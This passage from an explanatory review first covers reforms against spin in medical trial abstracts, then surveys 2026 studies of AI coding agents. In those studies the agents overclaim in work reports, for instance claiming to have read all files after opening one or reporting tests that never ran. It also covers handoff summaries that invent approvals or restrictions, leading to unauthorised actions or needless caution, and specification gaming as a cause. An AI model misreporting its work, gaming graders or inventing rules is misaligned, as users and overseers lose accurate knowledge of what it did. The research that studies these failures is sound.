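Subtracting the second score from the first gives a rough idea of which items improved. The four items outside the rarest five are the trial design, the numbers assigned, the primary result with its effect size, and harms. By December 2009, the enforcing journals' abstracts contained 2.5 of these on average, compared with about 2.9 if the earlier trend had continued. This shortfall may mean nothing, because the team fitted the two models separately and a straight-line trend can't keep rising when the maximum is four. But the lasting gain over the trend seems to have come from details of method, the numbers analysed and funding. There is little sign that enforcement sped up the reporting of effect sizes and harms, the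 two items that would do most to expose spin.

The study was not randomised. The journals chose their own policies, and editors who enforce a checklist may be stricter in other ways. Only two journals enforced it, both with far more staff than a typical journal, and the raters knew which journal each abstract came from. Still, the timing of the jump is good evidence that enforcement caused it, because general strictness would have raised scores before 2008 as well. The study can't separate the effect of the emails from that of the assistant editors' changes, and it did not measure accuracy or spin.

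### Later surveys

Years later, abstracts still did not fully follow the checklist. Hays, Andrews and colleagues (2016), in *Reporting quality of randomised controlled trial abstracts among high-impact general medical journals*, scored 463 abstracts that the same five journals published between 2011 and 2014. The abstracts met an average of 67% of a 19-item version of the checklist. *The Lancet* had the highest score, 78%, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* had the lowest, 55%. This fits the earlier finding that *The Lancet* enforced the checklist and the *New England Journal of Medicine* did not mention it, though a single cross-sectional comparison can't show that policy caused the gap.

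Some of the missing items, such as the funder's name, take only a few words to supply. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) cites a finding that fewer than 20% of trial abstracts in high-impact journals named the funder.

The broader evidence is more encouraging. A systematic review of ten studies, cited in the 2025 explanation, found that abstracts improved after 2008. For full papers, the *CONSORT 2025 statement* cites a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than journals that did not. Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove endorsement was the cause. Before-and-after comparisons of abstracts need similar caution, because scores in *Annals* and *The Lancet* were already rising before the list existed.

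### Whether more complete abstracts have less spin

Spin has not obviously declined since 2008. Boutron and colleagues found it in 58% of abstract conclusions from December 2006, all from trials with a non-significant primary outcome. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found spin in 78.4% of 51 abstracts from such trials, with no significant relation to the year of publication. It also cites rates of 62% to 85% from other branches of dentistry. In allergy and immunology, Hamdan and colleagues found spin in 53% of reports. These figures come from different fields and raters, so they cannot rule out a modest decline, but they do not suggest that reforms succeeded.

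*The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* (Khan, Riley and colleagues, 2022) compared abstracts from journals that did and did not recommend PRISMA. PRISMA is the equivalent of CONSORT for systematic reviews, which gather and assess earlier research on a question. Spin appeared in 1 of 29 abstracts from journals that recommended PRISMA and in 8 of 85 from journals that did not. The odds ratio was 0.34, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 2.87. With only nine spun abstracts, the comparison is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or considerable harm.

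Requiring complete abstracts can prevent some spin. In the robotic physiotherapy trials, an editor who enforced the checklist item on harms would have removed the most common kind of spin, but even enforcing the whole checklist would not have removed the second most common, an enthusiastic reading of a non-significant result. Complete abstracts may still do less harm if omissions mislead readers more than wording does, as the trials with readers tentatively suggest.

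### Headings and word limits

Structured abstracts, which have set headings such as "Methods" and "Results", spread through medical journals after a working group recommended them in 1987. According to the 2025 explanation, some studies found that they contain more information than traditional abstracts and make it easier to find. Headings could improve completeness because leaving one empty, such as "Harms", would be awkward.

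There is little reason to expect headings to improve accuracy, since all the deficient trial abstracts that Peacock and colleagues found had them. Headings could even make a misleading conclusion more influential, because a hurried reader can skip straight to it. In the survey by Barry and colleagues, headings made no significant difference to physicians' willingness to change treatment.

Many journals set their abstract word limits to match MEDLINE, the database behind most PubMed records, which used to cut abstracts off at 250 words. In 2000, MEDLINE raised its limit to 10,000 characters, or more than 1,000 words. But the group behind the 2008 list found that 250 to 300 words were enough to cover every item.

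Longer abstracts tend to be more complete. In a sample of 40 abstracts of COVID-19 trials, those with more words had significantly higher reporting scores. The sample was small, and careful authors may write more, so this does not show that raising the word limit improves abstracts. Length seems to matter less for spin, as Tier and colleagues found, probably because an overstated conclusion takes about as many words as a fair one.

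### Adding warnings for readers

Some journals also require authors to report a study's weaknesses. *Annals of Internal Medicine* has required a limitations section in abstracts since 2004, and PRISMA recommends that abstracts of systematic reviews describe the limitations of the evidence.

*Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (2014) tested this on 300 clinicians who had published clinical trials. The researchers chose 30 systematic review abstracts whose conclusions all favoured the treatment. They wrote a limitations section for each, one or two sentences and typically 27 words long, and left the conclusions unchanged. The sections mentioned problems such as small samples or a risk that unfavourable studies had never been published. Half of the clinicians read an abstract with this section and half read one without it.

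Confidence in the results averaged 4.4 out of 10 with the section and 4.6 without it, a difference of 0.19 points (confidence interval −0.37 to 0.74). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a one-point drop, which the interval excludes. Ratings of the treatment's benefit differed by 0.1 points (−0.4 to 0.7). In SPIIN, spin shifted readers' answers to a similar question by 0.71 points, so the result is barely compatible with a warning that fully cancelled an effect of that size.

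These readers may not have needed the warning, since more than half had worked on a systematic review and confidence was low in both groups. The trial does not show whether a limitations section would help less expert readers. It also did not test a more cautious conclusion, which might have affected readers more than a neutral sentence placed just above a favourable one.

Buffel du Vaure and colleagues tested whether readers become more sceptical when they learn who paid for a trial. They prepared three versions of 75 abstracts of industry-funded drug trials with favourable conclusions. One version mentioned neither funding nor conflicts of interest, one named the funding company, and one also listed the authors' financial ties to the industry, which in 58 of the trials included at least one author's employment by a company. The researchers randomly assigned 354 French general practitioners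 to read one abstract and rate their confidence in its conclusions from 0 to 10.

| Comparison | Difference in confidence (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Funding named, against neither | 0.2 (−0.6 to 1.0) |
| Funding and conflicts named, against neither | −0.4 (−1.3 to 0.4) |
| Funding and conflicts named, against funding alone | −0.6 (−1.5 to 0.2) |

None of the differences is significant, but the trial could have missed a useful effect. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues designed it to detect a standardised difference of 0.5, twice the effect of spin in SPIIN. The intervals are consistent with full disclosure lowering confidence by more than a point.

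Lower confidence would not necessarily have been an improvement either, because a label that makes readers distrust good and bad trials equally does not help them tell the two apart. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with invented trials, in which readers marked down industry-funded research regardless of its rigor.

Adding funding details makes an abstract more complete by the CONSORT checklist, so researchers surveying adherence would count it as progress. But the general practitioners' ratings suggest that it can leave readers' judgement largely unchanged.

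### Instructions to authors

Journals would save money if authors corrected their own abstracts. Pitkin and Branagan (1998), in *Can the accuracy of abstracts be improved by providing specific instructions*, ran a randomised trial to see whether they would. When a journal returned reviewed papers for revision, some authors also received instructions describing three common types of defect in abstracts. Pitkin and Branagan then compared the share of abstracts with at least one such defect between authors who received the instructions and those who did not.

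The instructions had no effect. Pitkin and colleagues later recalled that at one specialty journal, a quarter or more of the revised manuscripts had data in the abstract that nobody could verify in the body of the paper. Their authors had just been through peer review and were already revising their papers, so they could have checked.

*JAMA* responded by making its staff, rather than authors, responsible for checking abstracts. According to *The Need for Concrete Improvement*, an editorial in the journal, staff drew up quality criteria and, from the issue of 1 January 1998, used them to review and edit the abstract of every accepted article. The editorial calls accuracy "the bare minimum that should be expected of an abstract". Staff editing seems the measure most likely to reduce discordance, but it is hard to find out whether it did, because the count of inaccurate abstracts by Pitkin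 and colleagues covers articles from July 1996 to June 1997, before *JAMA* began its checks.

More than twenty years later, another trial tested instructions against spin. Ghannad (2021), in *Suboptimal reporting practices in biomedical research*, describes it as a collaborative field trial at the *BMJ*'s publishing group. The team randomly assigned 184 manuscripts submitted to *BMJ Open*, and authors in one group received short instructions about avoiding spin in the abstract's conclusion. The team could analyse 108 of the manuscripts and found no significant reduction in spin. A commentary in the *Drug and Therapeutics Bulletin* is titled *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature*.

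A trial of 108 manuscripts can rule out only a large effect. If the two groups were equal in size and about half of the conclusions had spin, the formula used for the migraine trial gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25/54 + 0.25/54), or about 19 percentage points either way. The trial would usually have failed to detect a ten-point drop in the rate of spin. A drop of that size would be worth having, since the instructions cost a journal almost nothing to send.

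It is puzzling that both trials failed when *Annals* and *The Lancet*, which also wrote to authors at the revision stage, succeeded. One difference is that those journals' editors sometimes made the changes themselves. Authors also received different kinds of requests. An author who forgot to name the funder can fix this in seconds once someone points it out, but an author who miscopied a figure has to find the mistake first. An author who believes in a treatment may sincerely think a warning about spin applies to other people.

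### Peer review

Peer reviewers are better placed than authors to notice spin, since they have less stake in the result and have to read the whole paper. One study compared the submitted and published versions of 128 reports of non-randomised studies, published in BioMed Central journals between 2011 and 2013, and examined the reviewers' comments on them.

The reviewers identified at least one example of spin in 70 of the manuscripts (55%). They pointed out 123 examples in all, and the authors completely deleted 82 of them (67%). But the reviewers missed spin in the abstract's conclusion in 97 reports (76%). For 19 manuscripts they asked the authors to add spin, and in 11 cases the authors did. Review improved the manuscripts as a whole but had little influence on the abstract's conclusion, which is the part readers are most likely to see.

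The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a US research funder, seems to have done better. It must by law publish a final report on every project it funds, after peer review. *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports* (Mayo-Wilson, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) examined the comments on 64 of these reports. Reviewers or editors had identified spin in 55 (86%), most often selective or exaggerated reporting.

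Authors addressed the comments in 47 of the 55 reports (85%), changing the text in 38 and giving a satisfactory reason for not changing it in nine. In the other eight, they had not addressed all the comments.

When a journal rejects a paper, the authors can submit it elsewhere with the spin intact. PCORI's editors can't reject a report, so they send it back until it meets their standards. All 64 reports went through at least one revision, and 44 went through two or more. The reviewers usually include a methodologist and a patient representative, and an associate editor combines their comments into specific requests.

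The study's design can't fully support the claim in its title. It had no control group, so some authors might have toned down their reports without being asked. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also checked only whether authors had responded to the comments, not whether the final reports were free of spin, and they could be generous about what counted. When a reviewer suggested that one abstract mention a possible source of bias, the authors mentioned it in the discussion section instead, and the researchers counted the comment as addressed. The results cover whole reports, which can run to 15,000 words, and the study gives no separate figure for abstracts.

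The review also had no visible effect on the journal articles from the same projects. The comments were relevant to 44 articles, and 27 of these (61%) contained the same spin. The rate was 63% among articles accepted before the PCORI review and 58% among those accepted after it. But for 58 of the 64 projects, the comments arrived after at least one article had been accepted or published, too late to change it.

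In both studies, authors usually made changes once someone had pointed to a particular passage. They deleted 67% of the examples at BioMed Central and changed 69% of the criticised reports at PCORI. The two percentages count different things, but they suggest that journals have more trouble noticing spin than getting authors to correct it. Khan, Riley and colleagues sensibly recommend training reviewers and editors to recognise spin. However, workshops did not clearly help the Japanese physicians, and training for reviewers would need its own trial.

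### What the successful measures had in common

| Measure | Design | Outcome changed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a checklist without enforcing it | Interrupted time series, 3 journals | No significant change in completeness | Moderate |
| Enforcing a checklist | Interrupted time series, 2 journals | Completeness improved | Moderate to good |
| Structured headings | Comparisons of formats | Completeness probably improved | Weak |
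| Longer abstracts | Correlation, 40 abstracts | Completeness possibly improved | Very weak |
| Limitations section | Randomised trial, 300 readers | No change in readers' confidence | Good for expert readers |
| Funding and conflict statements | Randomised trial, 354 readers | No significant change in readers' confidence | Moderate; rules out only a large effect |
| Instructions on accuracy | Randomised trial | Accuracy did not improve | Moderate |
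| Instructions on spin | Randomised trial, 108 manuscripts analysed | No significant change in spin | Moderate; rules out only a large effect |
| Ordinary peer review | Before and after, 128 reports | Some spin removed, little from abstract conclusions | Weak to moderate |
| PCORI review | Before and after, 64 reports, no control group | Authors addressed most comments on spin | Weak |

The measures that worked best had someone other than the author check the text, with the power to hold up publication or make the change directly. *Annals*, *The Lancet* and PCORI all did this. Publishing a list or sending instructions left the final check to the authors, and neither produced a clear improvement.

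The request also has to be specific. "State the number of patients analysed in each group" leaves little to argue about, as does a reviewer's comment on a particular sentence. Most authors probably think they already meet a request to "avoid spin". Independence alone is not enough, since ordinary peer reviewers were independent and still missed most of the spin in the abstracts' conclusions. As far as the study shows, nobody had given them a list of things to look for in the conclusions.

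This explanation relies on comparisons between studies that measured different outcomes in different journals and decades. Completeness may be easier to improve than accuracy or spin, in which case enforcement explains less of the improvement. A fairer test would randomly assign accepted papers to two groups. All authors would receive the same instructions, and an editor would then check the abstracts in one group against the results tables. Researchers would measure completeness, accuracy and spin in the published abstracts.

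## How AI agents' reports depart from the work they did

Usually nobody edits an AI agent's work report before the user reads it. But researchers can check these reports against software logs of what the agent did, which is more direct than checking a trial's abstract against a full paper by the same authors. Most of the comparisons below date from 2026, and nearly all concern agents that write or review software.

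### Long file reviews

Smyth and colleagues built a test called OverclaimBench, in which an agent reviews a folder of files, writes a one-page brief and reports how it scoped the review. The five tasks are looking for security problems in a billing service (100 files), looking for them in a company's computing infrastructure (100), deciding whether a payments service is ready for release (221), checking a collection of mathematical proofs (240), and planning a software team's next round of work from its backlog (519).

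The team ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Eight were commercial models, each run in its maker's own software. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

A file counts as touched if the agent's tools returned even one line of it that appears in no other file, which is a generous standard for the agent. Seeing only the file's name does not count. When a run left any file untouched, an AI judge compared the report with the list of untouched files. It classed the report as an admission if the agent disclosed the gap, an omission if the agent did not mention it, and an explicit overclaim if the agent claimed to have fully read files it had never opened. Omissions and explicit overclaims both count as misleading reports.

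Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In 409 of these (52.8%) they explicitly overclaimed, and in another 213 (27.5%) they did not mention the untouched files, so 80.4% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Explicit overclaims | Omissions | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 95% |
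| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 22 | 12 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 82% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 75% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 35 | 5 | 67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 59% |

As with spin, the ranking of the models depends on how a misleading report is defined. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it usually failed to mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 always mentioned gaps, and all of its misleading reports contained a false claim.

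In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proof files and reported that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6-terra was more careful in its report on the payments service, saying that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show the model what is in it. Claude Opus 5 opened 87 of the proofs and disclosed the gap in a single sentence, telling the user that the unread ones were "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

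The 80.4% applies only to incomplete runs, much as the 58% for spin in abstract conclusions applies only to trials with non-significant results. Of all 1,140 runs, 55% ended in a misleading report. Some of the remaining reviews were also less thorough than they looked, because an agent can touch a file by reading only one line of it. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

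When Smyth and colleagues had the same model judge each incomplete run eight times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were between omission and explicit overclaim, so the combined figure for the two is more reliable than the separate figures. This consistency does not show that people would agree with the model's verdicts.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding by using large folders and spreading the evidence across many files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The rates therefore describe long, tedious reviews rather than agents' work in general. Lack of room probably doesn't explain the commercial models' behaviour, because even the largest collection filled only about three-quarters of the smallest of their context windows (the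 amount of text a model can take in at once).

### Missed defects

An agent that skips some files may still find everything important. To test this, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each folder, such as full payment-card numbers stored where they should not be, and checked whether the brief mentioned them.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
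| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Incomplete, complete review claimed | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Runs in which the agent overclaimed missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of runs in which it touched every file. This ratio is based on counts of individual defects, though the paper at one point describes it as the relative chance of missing at least one. Runs in which the agent admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many of them came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find.

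Agents missed defects mostly because they had not read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen every line needed to identify them, and 1.8% when they had not. A false claim of completeness takes away the user's reason to look again, though it doesn't make the review itself worse. In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 left 59 of the 100 files unopened, reported that it had read the full source, and missed all four defects.

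### Delegating to subagents

Some agents can hand part of a task to subagents, which do the work and send back their findings. Splitting a long review this way might make it more complete. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six models in 1,200 further runs, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the rest.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
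| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all runs | 46% | 31% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. The last row, calculated from their counts, is more encouraging, since users would receive about a third fewer misleading reports with subagents. The fourth row also compares different sets of runs. With subagents, an agent may have missed only a few files and so had less reason to notice the gap. Still, when a review with subagents was incomplete, the report almost never disclosed it.

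More capable models in the same family were no more likely to disclose a gap. False claims of a complete review were roughly as common in runs that covered under 10% of the material as in runs that covered almost everything.

### Ordinary coding sessions

The best evidence on everyday use comes from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and compared 435 work reports with the records that preceded them. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

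Allowing for sampling error, the true figure for similar sessions would be between about 33% and 42%. Yang and colleagues do not present this figure as an estimate for the whole collection or for all coding agents. The logs come from developers who chose to publish them, and companies' private projects are missing. The count includes claims that went further than the record supported, which OverclaimBench would not necessarily count. It leaves out claims that the annotators could not settle, some of which may be unfaithful. The closest OverclaimBench figure is the 55% of all runs, because both figures cover all reports, not only those on incomplete work.

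Yang and colleagues wanted to see what kinds of claims agents get wrong, so they separately collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent conceded the point. They classified 339 claims, placing a few in more than one category.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", when the agent had pushed the work to the wrong place |
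| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | 14 items on a to-do list that had ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | One component named as the cause of silent audio, without a test that isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A new version called "healthy" because of a check on the old one |

The collection method probably affects these shares. A user quickly notices that a program still crashes but may never count the items on a list, so overstated success could make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of those collected.

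Within the largest category, 110 claims presented unfinished work as complete, 71 described behaviour under some condition that the program didn't handle, and 56 presented an intermediate step as proof of the final result. The last group includes the agent's report that its edit to repair the missing database tables "ensures tables exist". For that to be true, the program had to call the set-up routine when it started, the routine had to pass its commands to the database, and the database had to create the tables before anything looked for them. The agent had written the calls, but the routine discarded the commands.

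A checker who asked only whether the agent had made the edit would have passed this report. Catching the error required reading the routine closely or listing the tables after a restart. The user in effect did the latter by restarting the server.

A passing test can create the same false confidence. In another session, an agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging and tested it against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the program should now start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

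Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was under six minutes. The agent spent some of that time finishing or repairing the work, which the user would have needed anyway.

*AgentSWE* (2026) tested how well coding agents build and improve other agents, and its results suggest that false reports tend to claim success. The record contradicted nine of the agents' final reports, all of which claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In four of the nine, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. The numbers are small, and an agent that has finished a task has little reason to report failure, but the pattern resembles the lung cancer abstracts, where nine of eleven discordant conclusions favoured the new treatment.

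### What a report leaves out

Even an accurate report omits most of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,115 SWE-chat sessions that had both a final report and a log. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. This is not in itself a sign of bad reporting, since a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log. When the developer later changed the agent's code, the share of actions left out was only 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

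They also measured whether a report looks more like the agent's original plan or like what the agent did. The further the agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan (a correlation of 0.55). Part of this correlation follows from how they scored the match, which makes it less worrying. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, a report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log, so only reports from sessions that departed from the plan could match the plan better.

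In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the loss of useful information. They recorded agents working on 37 programming problems and wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened, such as which attempts had failed and which risks remained. An AI model then answered the questions using different sources.

| What the reader had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
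| The agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record | 92.7% |

The agents themselves answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, so they had the information when they wrote the reports. In 30 cases where hidden tests confirmed that the final repair worked, the gap between the reports and the full record was still 34.8 percentage points. Many of the questions concerned details no supervisor would need, but the gap was about as large, at 36 points, among the questions that two AI models both considered relevant to supervision.

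An agent working with Django, a widely used framework for building websites, found that on some sites, changing a password and then visiting from another device could cause a server error instead of a normal logout. Its reports left this out. More often, the reports mentioned something but gave too little detail to be useful. One human annotator put 55% of the lost information in this group and 42% in the group that the reports did not mention at all. The other annotator put 59% and 34% in these groups. Xu and colleagues then tested additions to the reports for 99 points that had been mentioned in too little detail. Adding another bare mention of each point did not detectably improve the reader's answers, but adding evidence from the record did help.

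### Complaints from users

Users' complaints are less suitable for estimating how often agents' reports are wrong, because users don't complain about errors they haven't noticed. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 coding sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent. The agent had described its own work inaccurately in 22.58% of these episodes. Yang and colleagues started their collection of disputed claims from the same episodes, and both teams used SWE-chat, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

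Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of problem episodes that involved inaccurate reporting rose. Problems overall became less frequent relative to the number of user messages, so false reports did not necessarily become more common. When Tang and colleagues separated agents in code editors from those in the command line, the share rose in both groups, but neither rise was statistically significant.

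*Babysitting AI Agents* covers a wider range of complaints, drawn from 163,487 Reddit posts. A language model found 6,623 descriptions of agents failing to carry out tasks as users expected. Of these, 10.3% were about agents misreporting their actions. The figure was 17.3% when false accounts of available tools, files and sources were included.

These percentages are shares of complaints, so they may not reflect how common each failure is. The same researchers asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, and the answers had almost no correlation (0.03) with how often each failure appeared on Reddit. Users also tended to rate the most serious failures as the hardest to notice, and they considered misreported actions both serious and hard to notice.

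### Notes for later sessions

Agents also write reports for themselves. When an agent's history grows too long, the agent summarizes it, the software discards most of it, and the agent continues from the summary. Often no person reads the summary. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) tested whether these handoff summaries misstate what the agent is allowed to do. The tasks were artificial, such as updating customer records, and came with a ledger of which actions needed approval.

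False approvals and restrictions were uncommon. In fresh tests of two small open-weight models, two AI readers confirmed an invented or exaggerated restriction in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries, and a false approval in 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates could be higher because the readers saw only summaries that a simple program had flagged. Larger commercial models might behave differently.

A false approval in a summary can lead an agent to take unauthorised actions. In one case, someone approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval, but the summary recorded only the approval and its condition. Chu restarted agents from the same point several times, with and without the false sentences. The agents took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs with the original summaries and in 7 of 120 when neutral filler replaced those sentences. With the full history, they took none. Chu chose this pooled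 comparison after seeing the data, and a later set of runs showed a smaller drop, from 17 of 48 to 11 of 48.

The evidence on false restrictions is weaker. In the main planned test, removing them did not significantly change how often agents asked for unnecessary confirmation, and a follow-up found only a fragile effect. Many of these restrictions seem to have started before the summary. In an early set of tasks, the agent had usually guessed during its work that an ordinary action might need approval, and the guess became a rule in the summary.

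### Matching the errors to spin

Several of these errors have close counterparts in medical abstracts.

| Error by an AI agent | Example | Closest counterpart in abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Omits the limits of the work | Describes a review without mentioning unread files | Omitting an unfavourable outcome |
| Calls a problem fixed without establishing it | The missing database tables | Claiming a treatment works despite a non-significant result |
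| Relies on a passing test that does not settle the question | The plugin and the mock client | Leading with a favourable secondary outcome |
| Promises results under conditions the work did not cover | A fix that fails for some existing database tables | Advice that goes beyond the patients studied |
| Presents a guess as the cause | The silent audio | Causal wording in a study that could not show a cause |
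| Gives a wrong number | The to-do list | Discordance, such as a mistyped sample size |
| Credits a check to the wrong version | The "healthy" new release | No close match |
| Reports an action it never performed | "All tests pass" when no test had run | No match |
| Invents a rule for its next session | A restriction in a handoff summary | No match |

The statements are paired by how they mislead, and readers may respond differently to the two statements in a pair. For example, a secondary outcome in a trial is still a measurement on patients, while a test against a mock client may give no information about the real program.

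The most important difference is that AI agents sometimes report actions they never took. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked a sample of claims by hand and found agents reporting that tests had passed, that they had pushed code to a shared repository and that they had opened a request to merge code, when the logs contained no record of these actions. The medical equivalent would be an abstract describing a trial arm that never existed. Researchers do sometimes fabricate data, but studies of spin and discordance take a paper's results as given, so they would not detect fabrication or count it in their rates.

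Invented restrictions also differ from spin because they make an agent more cautious than it needs to be and do not make its work look better.

### Why agents might overclaim

The leading explanation is the incentive described earlier, in which training rewards reports that look complete if graders do not check them against the record. This hardly matters on an easy task, where doing the work takes little effort, but on a long one an agent can claim in one sentence to have read another 200 files when reading them would take many more steps. Smyth and colleagues treat this as a case of specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the measure used in training but not its purpose.

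According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards favour working code and completion-oriented answers over accurate reporting, but they did not test this.

Smyth and colleagues' alternative explanation, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation, does not require that a grader was ever fooled. Suppose that every training task was easy enough for the model to do all the work it reported. A model that had learned to finish the work would then behave the same as one that had learned to announce that the work was finished, so training could not have separated them. They would behave differently only after release, on a task that took long, tedious work to finish.

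No one has shown that either mechanism caused the OverclaimBench results, and Smyth and colleagues left testing them to future work. Both mechanisms would produce false reports on long tasks, so the results don't distinguish between them. Evidence that graders had accepted false reports during training would favour the first, but for most of these models only the developers could look for it.

Some false statements in agents' reports may have nothing to do with rewards for looking finished. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one defective proof and asked it to sign the proof off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and certified that version. In those runs it also reported checking the argument line by line, although the faulty step was the only one in the file without a justification. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described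 the version it expected. An agent could similarly misreport a file review by describing what such a review normally involves.

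## How people and AI models judge AI work from a summary

A misleading report does little harm if its reader notices the problem. Researchers have only recently begun to test how often readers notice. Their experiments with people had 12 to 20 participants, far fewer than the 300 in SPIIN. Tests on AI models are larger, but many used models that are now out of date.

### People checking an agent's answer

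*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that controls a web browser, runs code and handles files. Its standard display lists every step with screenshots, adds a short summary after each group of steps, and ends with a final answer.

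In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the display, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two of them. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

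People noticed some of these errors but accepted the work anyway. One participant saw that a recipe was missing and decided the list was good enough. Another noticed that the agent was not using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The second study compared three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand from recorded runs: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a "specification" listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged whether each answer was right. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement.

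| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | 65% | 100% |

Each display was tested on different tasks, so the flowchart may simply have had the hardest ones. With all three displays, though, participants were much better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

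For the last study, the team combined the specification with the full list of steps and linked the two. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard display and four with the redesigned one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Standard display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
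| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The published averages fit only one set of counts, in which participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and rejected two right answers with the standard display and none with the new one. The redesign therefore did not help participants catch more errors.

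The redesigned display may have made errors harder to suspect. With the standard display, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and this doubt could have prompted them to look again. With the redesigned display, the difference disappeared. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 11 judgements per display and its confidence interval only just excludes zero. The time saving is even less certain. It was largest when people correctly identified an error (271 seconds with the standard display, 230 with the redesigned one), and even then the confidence interval includes zero.

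The redesigned display put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent had logged as met, even when the log was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the extra confidence.

### Comparing sources

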